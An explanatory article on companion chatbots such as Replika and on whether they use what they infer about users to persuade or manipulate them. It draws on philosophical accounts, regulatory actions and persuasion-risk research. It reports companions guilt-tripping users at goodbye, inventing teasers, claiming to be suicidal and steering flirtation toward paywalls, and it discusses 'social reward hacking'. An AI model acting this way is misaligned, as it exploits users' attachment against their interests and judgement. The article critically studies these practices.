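# How chatbots model their users' psychology, and whether they use it to persuade and manipulate

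## Companion chatbots and the line between persuasion and manipulation

Companion chatbots are sold as friends, partners or confidants rather than as tools for tasks. A session with a general assistant can end once it answers a question, but a companion keeps up one character and one relationship from day to day. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) treats that continuity as the defining feature. Replika, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai and PolyBuzz are among the best-known apps. Their users talk about divorces, illnesses and quarrels at work, and the software can draw on all of it in later replies. Critics accuse some of the apps, Replika above all, of using users' closeness to the chatbot to press them to stay and to buy.

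Researchers want to know how much chatbots work out about their users, and whether that knowledge is used to change what users believe, choose or pay for. Experimenters use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or choices, fair or unfair, while many philosophers reserve the word for fair influence through giving reasons. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through trickery, pressure or exploiting a known weakness. Researchers can measure persuasion simply by asking people the same question before and after a chat. To call the result manipulation, they also need a theory of what was wrong with the way the chatbot influenced people, and philosophers disagree about what that theory should be.

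Nobody has an exact count of companion app users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, estimates tens of millions, according to the Irish Examiner article *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report*. That looks cautious. Talkie alone had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026, according to *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a market report from the Chinese newswire 中华网, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) refers to hundreds of millions of users worldwide. Because downloads, accounts and monthly users give very different totals, tens of millions is the safer figure to rely on.

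### How the apps work and earn money

A companion app runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some companies build their own models. Character.AI used to, but switched to further training open-weight models, which anyone can download, to save money, according to court papers described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

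The app gives the model a persona prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed before every conversation. The instructions might be to play Theo, a 29-year-old who teases gently and is fond of the user. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the app also runs a memory store. After a chat, software saves facts worth keeping, such as a sister's name or the date of an operation. When the user comes back, the app adds the entries that look relevant alongside the persona prompt. The character seems to remember the user because these facts are now part of the text the model is continuing.

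A company can change the model itself by training it further, either on sample chats in the tone it wants or on people's approval of its replies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers using approval usually first fit a reward function, a formula that predicts which replies people will like, and then adjust the model towards replies that score well on it.

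The last component is the interface, which consists of the chat window, notifications, locked features and upgrade buttons. Programmers write much of this by hand. This matters when assigning blame, because a coaxing notification may come from a marketing team and a coaxing reply from the model, and the user cannot tell which is which.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, often in combination. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all but the wellness app Flourish sold premium add-ons. ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang charges 25 yuan a month for a subscription and also sells paid story chapters and a virtual currency called "cat food", at one yuan per hundred units. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months, according to 虎嗅网's *字节跳动猫箱iOS内购收入超2200万美元，AI陪伴应用商业化路径受关注*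 (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In early 2026 Maoxiang earned more than any other generative AI app on Chinese iPhones, including ByteDance's general assistant Doubao, though it had one to three million monthly users while Doubao had 200 million daily users.

All of these revenue models reward engagement (how long, how often and how much people use a product), as De Freitas and colleagues point out. They reward it unequally, because every reply uses computing time that the company must pay for. An extra hour of chat brings in money on an app with advertisements, but on a subscription app it is a cost that pays off only if it keeps the subscriber from leaving. Character.AI's revenue fell short of its computing costs. Subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million a month and revenue from all sources at $5.3 million, while computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, according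 to figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, then filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with about 12 million users, according to 虎嗅网. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement, warned that the platform would close if no buyer came forward.

### Having information, using it and intending an effect

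Suppose a user called Ines has told her companion chatbot, Theo, that she has lived alone since her divorce and hates letting people down. There are several steps between the app having this information and using it to influence her, but people who argue about manipulation often skip them.

A companion app has information about a user if it has stored a note in its memory, or if the model has inferred something from how she writes. The app uses that information only if it changes the app's replies. For a stored note, a tester can check this by deleting the note and running the same conversation again. A chatbot's user model is everything it has inferred about the user that affects its replies. Part of the user model may be in a readable file and part in the language model's internal activations, where researchers look for it with simple classifiers called probes.

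Intending an effect means, roughly, producing a reply because of what it will do to Ines. A chatbot can use what it knows about her without intending an effect, and the reverse is also possible. Theo may mention the divorce and sound kind without aiming at anything further. Or a company may try to keep every user online with the same stock plea, which requires no knowledge of Ines.

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do from what they believe, want and feel. It requires more than a user model, which could be as simple as "woman, about forty, tired". A system with theory of mind could work out that Ines believes Theo waits for her, wants not to disappoint him, and will therefore stay if he sounds sad. This would help the system target its manipulation, but it could also manipulate her without theory of mind. A line that kept thousands of earlier users talking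 may keep Ines talking too, even if the system predicts nothing about her in particular.

### Three replies to a goodbye

Suppose Ines tells Theo, her companion chatbot, at 11:40 p.m. that she has to go because her shift starts at six. Theo could remind her that she wanted to write to her landlord before tomorrow's deadline and ask whether she would like to do it now. He could try to make her feel guilty by asking whether she is really leaving already and saying that he will sit alone in the dark until she is back. Or he could use a teaser, saying that before she goes, he has been meaning to tell her something about last Sunday, even though he has nothing to tell her. The guilt and the teaser are based on real examples. De Freitas and colleagues quote one companion pleading, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

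Any of these might keep Ines up for another half hour, so all of them are persuasion in the broad sense. The reminder relies most on stored facts about her, but it is also the least suspect, provided the deadline is real, because it gives her a reason she can weigh against sleep. Personal data in a reply is therefore not, by itself, a good sign of manipulation.

The problem with the other replies is less obvious than it seems. Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), groups the main accounts of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

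None of Theo's replies bypasses reason if that means skipping deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, because Ines thinks about each of them. A more workable version equates manipulation with hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities, where "covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. The teaser fits this definition well enough, since it works only while Ines doesn't see that it is empty, but the guilt reply fits badly, since she can see that Theo's words are meant to keep her there.

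Susser and colleagues accept this consequence. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind, and strictly speaking, the manipulator succeeds only when the target remains unaware. Noggle's survey treats the same cases as a problem for the theory, because nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people often call them manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also give guilt trips as the classic exception, but they keep covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails.

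One repair is to require that the aim be hidden, even if the influence is visible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies ways of exposing manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation this way, as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Noggle's survey gives the counterexample of a teenager nagging for a phone, who hides nothing. This objection is weaker for a companion app. Theo claims to want companionship, while the business behind him gains when users stay, so if Ines takes his sadness at face value, that aim is hidden from her. But many users know exactly what the business gains, and some may still feel guilty. The hidden-aim definition doesn't cover those users.

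Trickery accounts do better here. They say that a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, which can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The teaser plants a false belief. The guilt reply makes Ines feel guilty about abandoning someone in the dark, which doesn't suit the situation unless chatbots have feelings of that sort. The reply can therefore count as trickery even when Ines sees what it is for. Trickery accounts have more trouble with influence that involves nothing false. If Theo simply asked Ines eleven times to stay, she might give in from weariness without forming any false beliefs.

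That case is an example of pressure, which makes refusal more unpleasant but stops short of coercion. Noggle's survey includes the example of a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it for the sake of the relationship. Theo's guilt reply works the same way. The teaser puts little or no pressure on Ines, but most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

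Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in a 1978 paper that the survey discusses. He argued that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and that pressure counts as manipulation only when it targets such a weakness. This is perhaps the most useful of the accounts for chatbots, because it shows when the user model matters. If the app sends every user the line about the dark, it relies on ordinary politeness. If it picks the same line for Ines because it has noted that she hates letting people down, it exploits something it has learned about her.

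Accounts that define manipulation as trickery or pressure cover the cases but don't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers conclude that no single feature unites them, and that "manipulation" names a loose family. The working definition above, influence that gets round a person's judgement, is similarly loose. It counts the guilt and the teaser as manipulation, but not the reminder.

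### The problem of intent

The definition from Susser and colleagues includes the word "intentionally", and other accounts also require an intention. This requirement fits Iago but fits a chatbot badly, because it is quite possible that nobody wrote or intended Theo's guilt reply. An employee wrote that Theo should be affectionate. The model had learned from novels full of lovers who beg each other to stay, and training on approval then favoured whatever users liked.

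The requirement that manipulation be intentional is already questionable in some human cases. Noggle's survey reports Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about the means. It also describes Kate Manne's example of a woman whose lavish presents work to make her relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. For software, philosophers have suggested dropping the requirement, keeping it and denying that algorithms manipulate, or using the word "manipulation" more loosely. Michael Klenk thinks the fault lies in a lack of concern for whether an influence gives people reasons, and a careless designer could be at fault in much the same way. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, also looks to the designer's intention, or to harm that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence. It acknowledges that intention is harder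 to trace once a system acts independently of its designer.

Carroll and colleagues take a more practical approach, describing manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). None of these requires that a designer intended the manipulation or that the system has a mind.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. To find an incentive to influence a person, an analyst draws a causal diagram and looks for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through that person. If training rewards long chats, Theo's reply can raise the reward by making Ines feel guilty, which keeps her typing. If the reward depends only on a paid rater's view of the reply, the path runs through the rater instead. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the model may be too weak to learn it, or training may be too short.

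Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about inner experience. Under one set of criteria they cite, from Henry Ashton, the system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Theo clearly had alternatives. It is harder to tell whether the model foresaw anything, because its representation of the world can't easily be inspected. Another test would be to retrain the model under conditions where guilt no longer lengthened chats. If the guilt-inducing lines then faded from its replies, they were probably there because they had kept users talking.

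Carroll and colleagues warn that dropping intent from the definition of manipulation would make it too broad. A model that tries out replies at random will eventually produce a guilt trip. That reply might be covert, harmful and even rewarded, but a single instance still looks more like an accident than manipulation. They want the definition to capture a systematic pattern.

The paper's treatment of covertness is the least convincing of the four. It suggests that someone who sees an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Suppose Ines sees through the guilt-inducing reply and stays anyway, annoyed with herself. "Pressured" describes her better than "coerced", because she could have closed the app, and coercion, by the definition the paper quotes elsewhere, leaves a person only one acceptable option.

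Deciding whether something is harmful requires a value judgement. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, all things considered. Ines lost half an hour of sleep and perhaps got some comfort on a bad night. Somebody has to weigh the comfort against the lost sleep, and the company that logs the half hour as engagement is not neutral.

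## How Replika kept users and sold subscriptions

Luka, a software company in San Francisco, launched Replika in 2017. Chow (2025) writes in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to give lonely people a supportive friend who would always be there. Users create a companion and choose whether it acts as a friend, a therapist, a mentor or a romantic partner. The replies became more varied as language models improved, and Luka programmed the companions to hold romantic conversations.

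Replika's basic app is free, but the company began charging a subscription for romantic and intimate features. TweakTown, relaying other press reports, described companions that started to flirt and then told users they would need a US$70 upgrade to go further, to "erotic roleplay" that included "spicy selfies" and explicit messages.

Critics of Replika often conflate its use of flirting to sell subscriptions with the kind of pleading at goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A companion that sounds hurt when someone leaves uses guilt to keep them talking longer, while one that flirts and then names a price uses desire to make a sale. Researchers have counted how often companions plead, but most of the evidence on the selling comes from users' complaints and from advocacy groups.

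### The loss of erotic role-play

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. The regulator had started from press reports and a preliminary look at the service, and it was mainly worried about children. Its full decision two years later, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), describes a sign-up form that asked for a name, an email address and a gender but no age. Replika did not block users who said they were minors, and its replies could be sexually explicit.

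Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users for months now changed the subject or turned them down. Users on Reddit described the change as a break-up or a bereavement, and moderators of the Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. Some users had paid for a year in advance, largely for erotic role-play.

The Italian order doesn't fully explain the change, because it covered only people in Italy and the handling of their data. In March Luka restored the feature only for existing customers. It told the Garante in a letter of 31 March that users active on 1 February 2023 could have sexual conversations but new users could not.

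The grief shows that many users had become strongly attached. It is weaker evidence of how the attachment arose, because users would miss the app whether it had manipulated them or simply comforted them. Luka also removed a feature that people were paying for, which suggests that it wasn't thinking only of sales, perhaps because it feared regulators or app stores more than cancellations. Users learned that the company could change their partner's character overnight and that a subscription gave them no say in it.

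### What the Italian regulator punished

In June 2023 the regulator agreed to suspend the block if Luka met certain conditions. These included an age check at sign-up and a waiting period to stop a child whom the app had refused from immediately entering another date of birth. Luka promised to end sexual conversations in Italy. It planned a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that the paid version would be safer because a payment card helps confirm that the user is an adult.

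The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka had answered at length in 2023, but this time it neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In April 2025 the Garante concluded that, on the day of the original order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks. It dropped a further charge under the rules on children's consent, reasoning that Luka did not offer the service to minors. The Garante announced the €5 million fine in a May 2025 press release, *AI*. Luka did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose story Insurance Journal ran as *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

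The Italian fine was for data protection breaches, none of which was manipulation. The regulator did object that Replika gave children and other vulnerable people unsuitable replies, but it raised this while explaining why age checks were necessary. It made no finding about appeals to guilt, upgrade prompts or the timing of either, so the fine does not prove that Replika manipulated its customers.

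The decision sets out what Luka told the regulator about how the app worked. Users could mark a reply with "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive", and could rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka stripped names and other identifiers from short pieces of the surrounding conversation, shuffled the pieces, and used them with the ratings to improve its language model. Luka therefore trained Replika at least partly on user approval. The letters don't show whether this taught the model to flirt or to plead. A user might well mark a flirtatious reply "love", but users could also report a reply as offensive, and Luka said it used those reports to train the model to avoid such replies.

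Luka also told the regulator that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing and did not profile users. Those statements matter for the American complaint, which is about when Replika prompted users to pay.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 28 January 2025 three groups that campaign on technology policy, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint against Luka with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They accused Luka of deceptive and unfair trade practices and asked the FTC to investigate. Anyone can make such a request, and the FTC need not act on it. The complainants choose the evidence, and the company has had no formal chance to answer.

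The allegations about advertising are the easiest to check. In *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the Tech Justice Law Project alleges that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching, and misstated scientific research. The groups also allege that some testimonials came from users who did not exist, and that the advertisements attached real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. An investigator with access to Luka's records could establish whether the testimonials came from real customers without relying on any theory of manipulation.

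In the complaint, the groups also argue that Luka deceived users into unhealthy attachments by making the chatbots as human-like as possible. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Chow that the bots were designed "to manipulate people into spending more time online", and Encode called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data". These are claims about Luka's purpose, and nobody outside the company has published the internal documents that would show it. The human-like features are not in doubt. Chow describes companions with elaborate backstories about family and past relationships, and a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. But a designer might add a diary to make the companion better company, to make it harder to leave, or for both reasons.

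### From flirtation to the upgrade screen

The alleged sales method starts with quick intimacy, well before any mention of money. Chow cites 2023 research which found that Replika companions tried to speed up relationships, for example by giving presents and starting conversations about confessing love, and that users became attached in as little as two weeks. Hiner calls this "love-bombing". This step has the most research behind it, but the research describes attachment. It doesn't show how many of those users later bought anything, or whether they would have become just as attached without the presents.

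Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Replika AI chatbot allegedly engages in sexual harassment including toward minors* describes a study of app reviews in which users said the chatbot "teased" them with more intimate conversation if they subscribed. Other reviewers complained of repeated flirtation and unsolicited erotic selfies, and some of them said they were minors. Many independent reports of the same behavior are decent evidence that it happened, but they are poor evidence of how often, because annoyed users write more reviews than contented ones. Nobody can check the age of an anonymous reviewer.

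Namvarpour, one of the researchers, suggested that charging for sexual role-play might give the system an incentive to put enticing content into free conversations. Reviews can't test this hypothesis. The model could have learned to tease because teasing led to purchases, but only if Luka used purchase data in training. The training data Luka described to the Italian regulator consisted of reactions, satisfaction ratings and fragments of conversation. A simpler possibility is that a programmer wrote a rule that produced the teasing. Or the model may have flirted because it had learned from romantic text, and a filter then responded to every such conversation with an upgrade screen.

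The complaint, as Chow reports it, alleges that a companion sends a free user a "romantic" picture that the app has blurred, and that tapping on it opens a pop-up encouraging the user to buy the premium version. Screenshots could confirm this allegation, and it fits with the unrequested selfies in the reviews. The tactic requires no knowledge of the user, since the app could send the same picture to every free account on the third day.

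Whether the blurred picture is manipulation depends partly on what the user believes it is. Shops give out samples, and newspapers show the first paragraph of an article before asking for a subscription, but their customers know from the start that a business is selling something. The blurred picture is presented as a gift from a partner during a private conversation, and the user sees the price only after tapping it. If manipulation is understood as trickery, the user is tricked into believing that the companion wants to share something with them in particular. A user who has seen the trick before and taps anyway is harder to describe as deceived.

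The groups also allege that companions send messages about upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation. This is the most serious of the sales claims, because it suggests that Luka chose moments when people are least able to think carefully about a purchase. It is also the hardest to establish. The subscription unlocks sexual content, so an ordinary content lock would produce upgrade messages in sexual conversations even if nobody at Luka had considered the user's state of mind. A lock would less easily explain upgrade messages in emotional conversations that aren't sexual, such as one about a death in the family.

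A tester could separate the explanations by running scripted conversations on new free accounts. Some accounts would chat about cooking, some would flirt and some would describe a bereavement, and the tester would count upgrade messages per hundred replies in each group. If only the flirting accounts received more than the cooking accounts, the content lock would be enough to explain the difference. If the bereaved accounts also received more, Luka would need to explain why. The complaint, as its supporters describe it, gathers examples, which can show that such messages exist but not that they are more frequent when users are distressed. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, did include practical testing of Replika, but its main aim was to trace how features such as memory and constant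 availability create lasting, relationship-like engagement that can harm users.

Luka told the Italian regulator that it did not use conversations for marketing. Taken broadly, that would contradict the claim about emotional moments, but Luka may have meant something narrower, such as that it did not use chats to target advertisements. A content lock has to react to the conversation, if only by recognising that the latest message is sexual. Few people would call that marketing or profiling, but it would still show the user an offer at a moment of arousal.

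Luka gave the regulator a different reason for the paywall, which it listed among its methods of content control and said kept adult material out of reach of minors. It later presented card details as an additional age check. This argument has some merit, since a 13-year-old is less likely to have a credit card. But it doesn't explain why a companion should send a blurred sample to people who haven't paid. If some of those people are children, the sample undermines the paywall's purpose as a safety measure.

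### Guilt and money

Guilt can also keep users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues measured how often Replika and other companion apps answered a goodbye with an emotional appeal. Some users have reported worse than pleading. Chow mentions research in which users described companions that claimed to be suicidal. Someone who even half believes this has a strong reason not to close the app, with or without a romantic attachment.

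Public evidence shows only that Replika's companions sometimes tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, and that users report flirtation leading to a paywall. Researchers have measured the use of guilt, but not whether people who encountered it were more likely to buy, so the popular story that Replika makes people feel guilty until they pay goes beyond the evidence. Guilt could plausibly increase sales indirectly, since someone who stays longer sees more upgrade messages, and a subscriber who feels responsible for a companion may hesitate to cancel. A company could quickly check both explanations against its own usage logs.

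The distinction also matters for remedies, because Luka could remove every upgrade message from romantic conversations and keep the pleading, or train the companions to say goodnight without pleading and still sell blurred pictures.

### The company's replies and the benefits users report

Luka has said little in public about the sales allegations, and it did not respond to several requests from Chow about the complaint. A few months earlier, Kuyda had answered other criticism of the chatbots' behaviour by telling the Washington Post, "You just can't account for every single possible thing that people say in chat", and adding that the technology had improved a great deal. That is a fair reply to some of the criticism, because a language model can produce an unwanted sexual remark, or agree with a dangerous idea, without anyone at the company wanting it to. But it doesn't address the blurred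 pictures, because a person designed the pop-up with a price on it. Luka also told the Italian regulator about filters that detect talk of self-harm and prompt the model to change the subject or offer self-help resources.

The other defence of Replika comes from people who like it. Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, quotes Sarah Trainor, who says on Replika's website that her companion, Bud, taught her "to give and accept love again" and helped her through the pandemic and personal losses. The company picks the testimonials on its website, so they can't show what is typical, but any judgement about harm has to count the benefit they describe.

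The best-known evidence that Replika benefits its users is a survey of 1,006 students who used it, which Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024 as *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. The students were lonelier than students generally are, yet reported high levels of social support. Many used Replika in several ways at once, as a friend, a sort of therapist and a mirror for their own thoughts. Three percent of them, about 30 people, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, and this result attracted the most attention.

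Thirty such reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't measure Replika's effect on suicide. The survey had no comparison group of similar students without the app, so it can't show how many would have recovered anyway or found help elsewhere. It relied on people's own accounts of why they had felt better. It also covered people who were using Replika, so it probably missed anyone who had been upset enough by the app to delete it in the first week. A trial that gave Replika to some lonely students and not to others would provide much stronger evidence.

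The complaint about sales could still be right even if Replika helped the students as much as they believed, since the same person can get real comfort from a companion and face unfair pressure to pay for more of it. Comfort may make the pressure work better, because a user who gets nothing from Replika can ignore its offers without regret. The complaint also gives no reason to think that the students were mistaken about their own lives.

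### Replika in late 2026

Replika is still running and, according to Ellerton, reports more than 42 million registered users. That figure includes abandoned accounts, so it is a poor measure of how many people still talk to a companion. According to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026), Replika now says it has limited explicit romantic content and added active warnings against emotional dependence. Comments in user forums suggest that people still fall in love with their companions.

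There is some reason to want an outside check on those safeguards, because a safeguard that Luka reports may do little in practice. In July 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had built a system to recognise minors from what they wrote and make them confirm their age. When the regulator tested the app before its 2025 decision, the system reacted only if a user stated outright that they were under 18. Users could also sign up with a false date of birth and correct it afterwards without losing access. These failures may reflect the difficulty of recognising minors more than bad faith.

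Luka has appealed against the Italian fine, and in May 2026 the regulator's website still listed the appeal as pending. The regulator has also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. In March 2026 the Court of Rome upheld an appeal in a different case, against an earlier decision of the same regulator, according to a notice on the page of Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The company in that case was OpenAI (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), and the ruling does not affect Luka's fine.

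In the United States, the FTC has not confirmed any finding against Luka or settlement with it. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so its silence doesn't show whether it is pursuing the complaint. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote as a commissioner in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", which is discouraging for a complaint about emotional dependence. But under him the agency opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025 and asked companies, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. Mondaq's *FTC probes AI companion chatbots for risks to minors* lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and x.AI as the recipients, but not Luka.

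Apple will make a more immediate change by requiring an 18+ rating for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interaction. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that the requirement will take effect by 12 January 2027. In 2023 Luka pointed out to the Italian regulator that Replika was rated 17+, then the highest rating Apple allowed. The new rating affects who may download such an app, but the allegations about blurred pictures and upgrade messages also concern adults.

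## Three views of where the danger lies

People who agree on the facts about Replika still disagree about what it is an example of. On the growth view, it is a weak early version of something that will become far more influential as models improve and people spend more of their lives talking to them. On the product view, it is a new case of an old commercial practice, in which a company that earned money from attention chose designs that held attention. On this view, a better or worse language model would have changed little. Sceptics think the stories go beyond what has been measured, and that users are harder to influence and get more out of these apps than the critics assume.

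The camps overlap. Beth Barnes, who wrote the fullest early statement of the growth view, warned that it is easy to exaggerate worries about persuasion. Other writers in that camp discuss the companies' commercial motives at some length.

### Better models and more time with them

Barnes (2021) begins *Risks from AI persuasion*, written a year before ChatGPT appeared, by conceding much of the sceptics' case. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and she found no clear example of an easy way to change minds on a large scale. She also thought that because humans evolved among people who wanted to manipulate them, an untrusted stranger shouldn't be able to do so easily in a short conversation.

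She argues that the attempts at persuasion people have studied mostly involved very little contact, such as a canvasser's few minutes at the door. She thinks friends and partners, who have years, probably influence a person's views much more, though good data are hard to find. Nobody has been able to use that kind of influence on millions of people because human time is expensive. With chatbots, a company can give every user an attentive companion for hours a day, so AI could change opinions a great deal without being any better at persuasion than a person.

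Barnes also expected machine learning to be good at persuasion, partly because there is plenty of feedback on it. A company can try different messages on different users and see which work, or pay people to chat with a model and ask for their opinions afterward. She calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because experts have to check the explanations. If a developer only asks people whether they were convinced, the model will learn to convince them whether or not it is right.

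Task length matters too. Decisions about running a company take months or years to show results, so a model would get few chances to learn from them. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours. Even if the developer waits several days before asking what the person now thinks, a model can learn this task much more easily, and it can start by imitating skilled human persuaders. For these reasons she thought persuasive AI might arrive several years before AI that could carry out long-range plans. She acknowledged, however, that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe or act on, and that lasting changes are harder to measure.

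### The 30% forecast

Barnes defined a "companion bot" as an AI persona made for one particular person, who can talk to it as much as they like. There must be about an even chance that, after some months, the person has formed an emotional bond with the bot and wants to keep talking to it, and the bot affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever runs the bot must also have full control over the opinions it conveys.

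She gave a 30% chance that such a companion bot would be technically possible, with about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning, at least a year before AI capable of "long-horizon strategic planning". The estimate doesn't cover whether anyone would build one or how many people would use it. The timing condition could keep the number low even if companion bots were easy to make, because AI capable of such planning might follow less than a year later.

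She included that condition because she wanted to know whether persuasion could be a danger in its own right. Once AI can plan for months across many areas of life, she reasoned, the main worry is that it will seek power, with manipulation as just one of its tools. She gave the same 30% to an assistant bot that people would trust more than their friends for advice and allow to filter their news. She gave 15% to a much stronger persuader that could win the trust of half the people it talked to, even after they were warned it might lie. She called all of these "very made-up numbers".

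Five years later, her forecast looks accurate on attachment and adoption. Many users have plainly bonded with their companions, although they chose to have one, and her even odds of bonding apply to anyone who is given one. In her pessimistic scenario for this point, nearly all teenagers would have tried a companion and 30% of young single people would use one regularly. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of American teenagers had tried one by 2025 and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A few times a month is a loose standard for regular use, but the figures are fairly close to the pessimistic scenario. But Apple's coming 18+ rating is a partial, private version of the ban on romantic chatbots for under-18s in her optimistic scenario.

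Chatbots have also quickly become more persuasive in short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models changed people's views on British policy more than elite debaters did, in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did this with ordinary models and suitable instructions, without a special $100 million programme.

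Barnes seems to have been less accurate about how the persuasion would work. She guessed that persuading most people depends largely on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faked empathy and group loyalty. The models' advantage in these chats came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

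A 14-minute chat can't show whether months with a companion influence someone as much as an opinionated partner would. To find out, researchers would have to give companions different opinions, assign them to people at random and follow those people for months. The timing condition is also unsettled. If long-range planners arrive in 2027, a companion bot that was possible by 2025 would meet it, but one that first became possible in 2027 would not. So the persuasion part of the forecast, which made it alarming, remains unresolved.

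An early commenter on the essay thought even the companion bot was more extreme than anything likely within five years. The commenter worried more about cheaper censorship and more effective propaganda, neither of which would need chatbot personalities.

### Influence that nobody intends

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked to check its chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had not intended.

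They give several reasons why AI might become a stronger persuader than people. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. It doesn't get tired or worry about its reputation, so it can keep talking to someone who wears other people out. It can also check in with a user whenever that is most effective, and adjust its approach based on how its conversations with other users went.

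Their reasons for doubt are that a chatbot has no body language and no first-hand experience of the things it recommends, such as restaurants. Many people also distrust new technology or the company behind it, and the pressure to conform to a group may not carry over to a private chat with a machine. Voices and video avatars could make up for some of the missing body language, but distrust may last longer, particularly if companies act in ways that justify it.

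Burtell and Woodside are most concerned about who ends up with the power to persuade. They imagine a user whose virtual partner asks what they thought of a televised political debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. If millions of people had such partners, public opinion might depend on the few people who ran the systems. Or it might drift towards whatever made users more predictable and profitable, without anyone choosing that outcome. When they wrote, they called Replika basic because it had no long-term memory, but companion apps now routinely save facts about their users.

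*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) treats memory as important to how a chatbot gains influence. It argues that people feel they are in a relationship when each side affects the other, when neither could easily be replaced, and when past conversations carry over into new ones. Personalisation (fitting replies to facts known or inferred about one person) encourages all of this. A chatbot that also books appointments and answers emails gives the user further reasons to depend on it. Whether the chatbot feels anything makes little difference, because the user's perception of a relationship is enough.

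Their main worry is "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, a system uses social and relational cues to shape what a user wants and how they see things. It gains short-term rewards, such as longer chats, more personal disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

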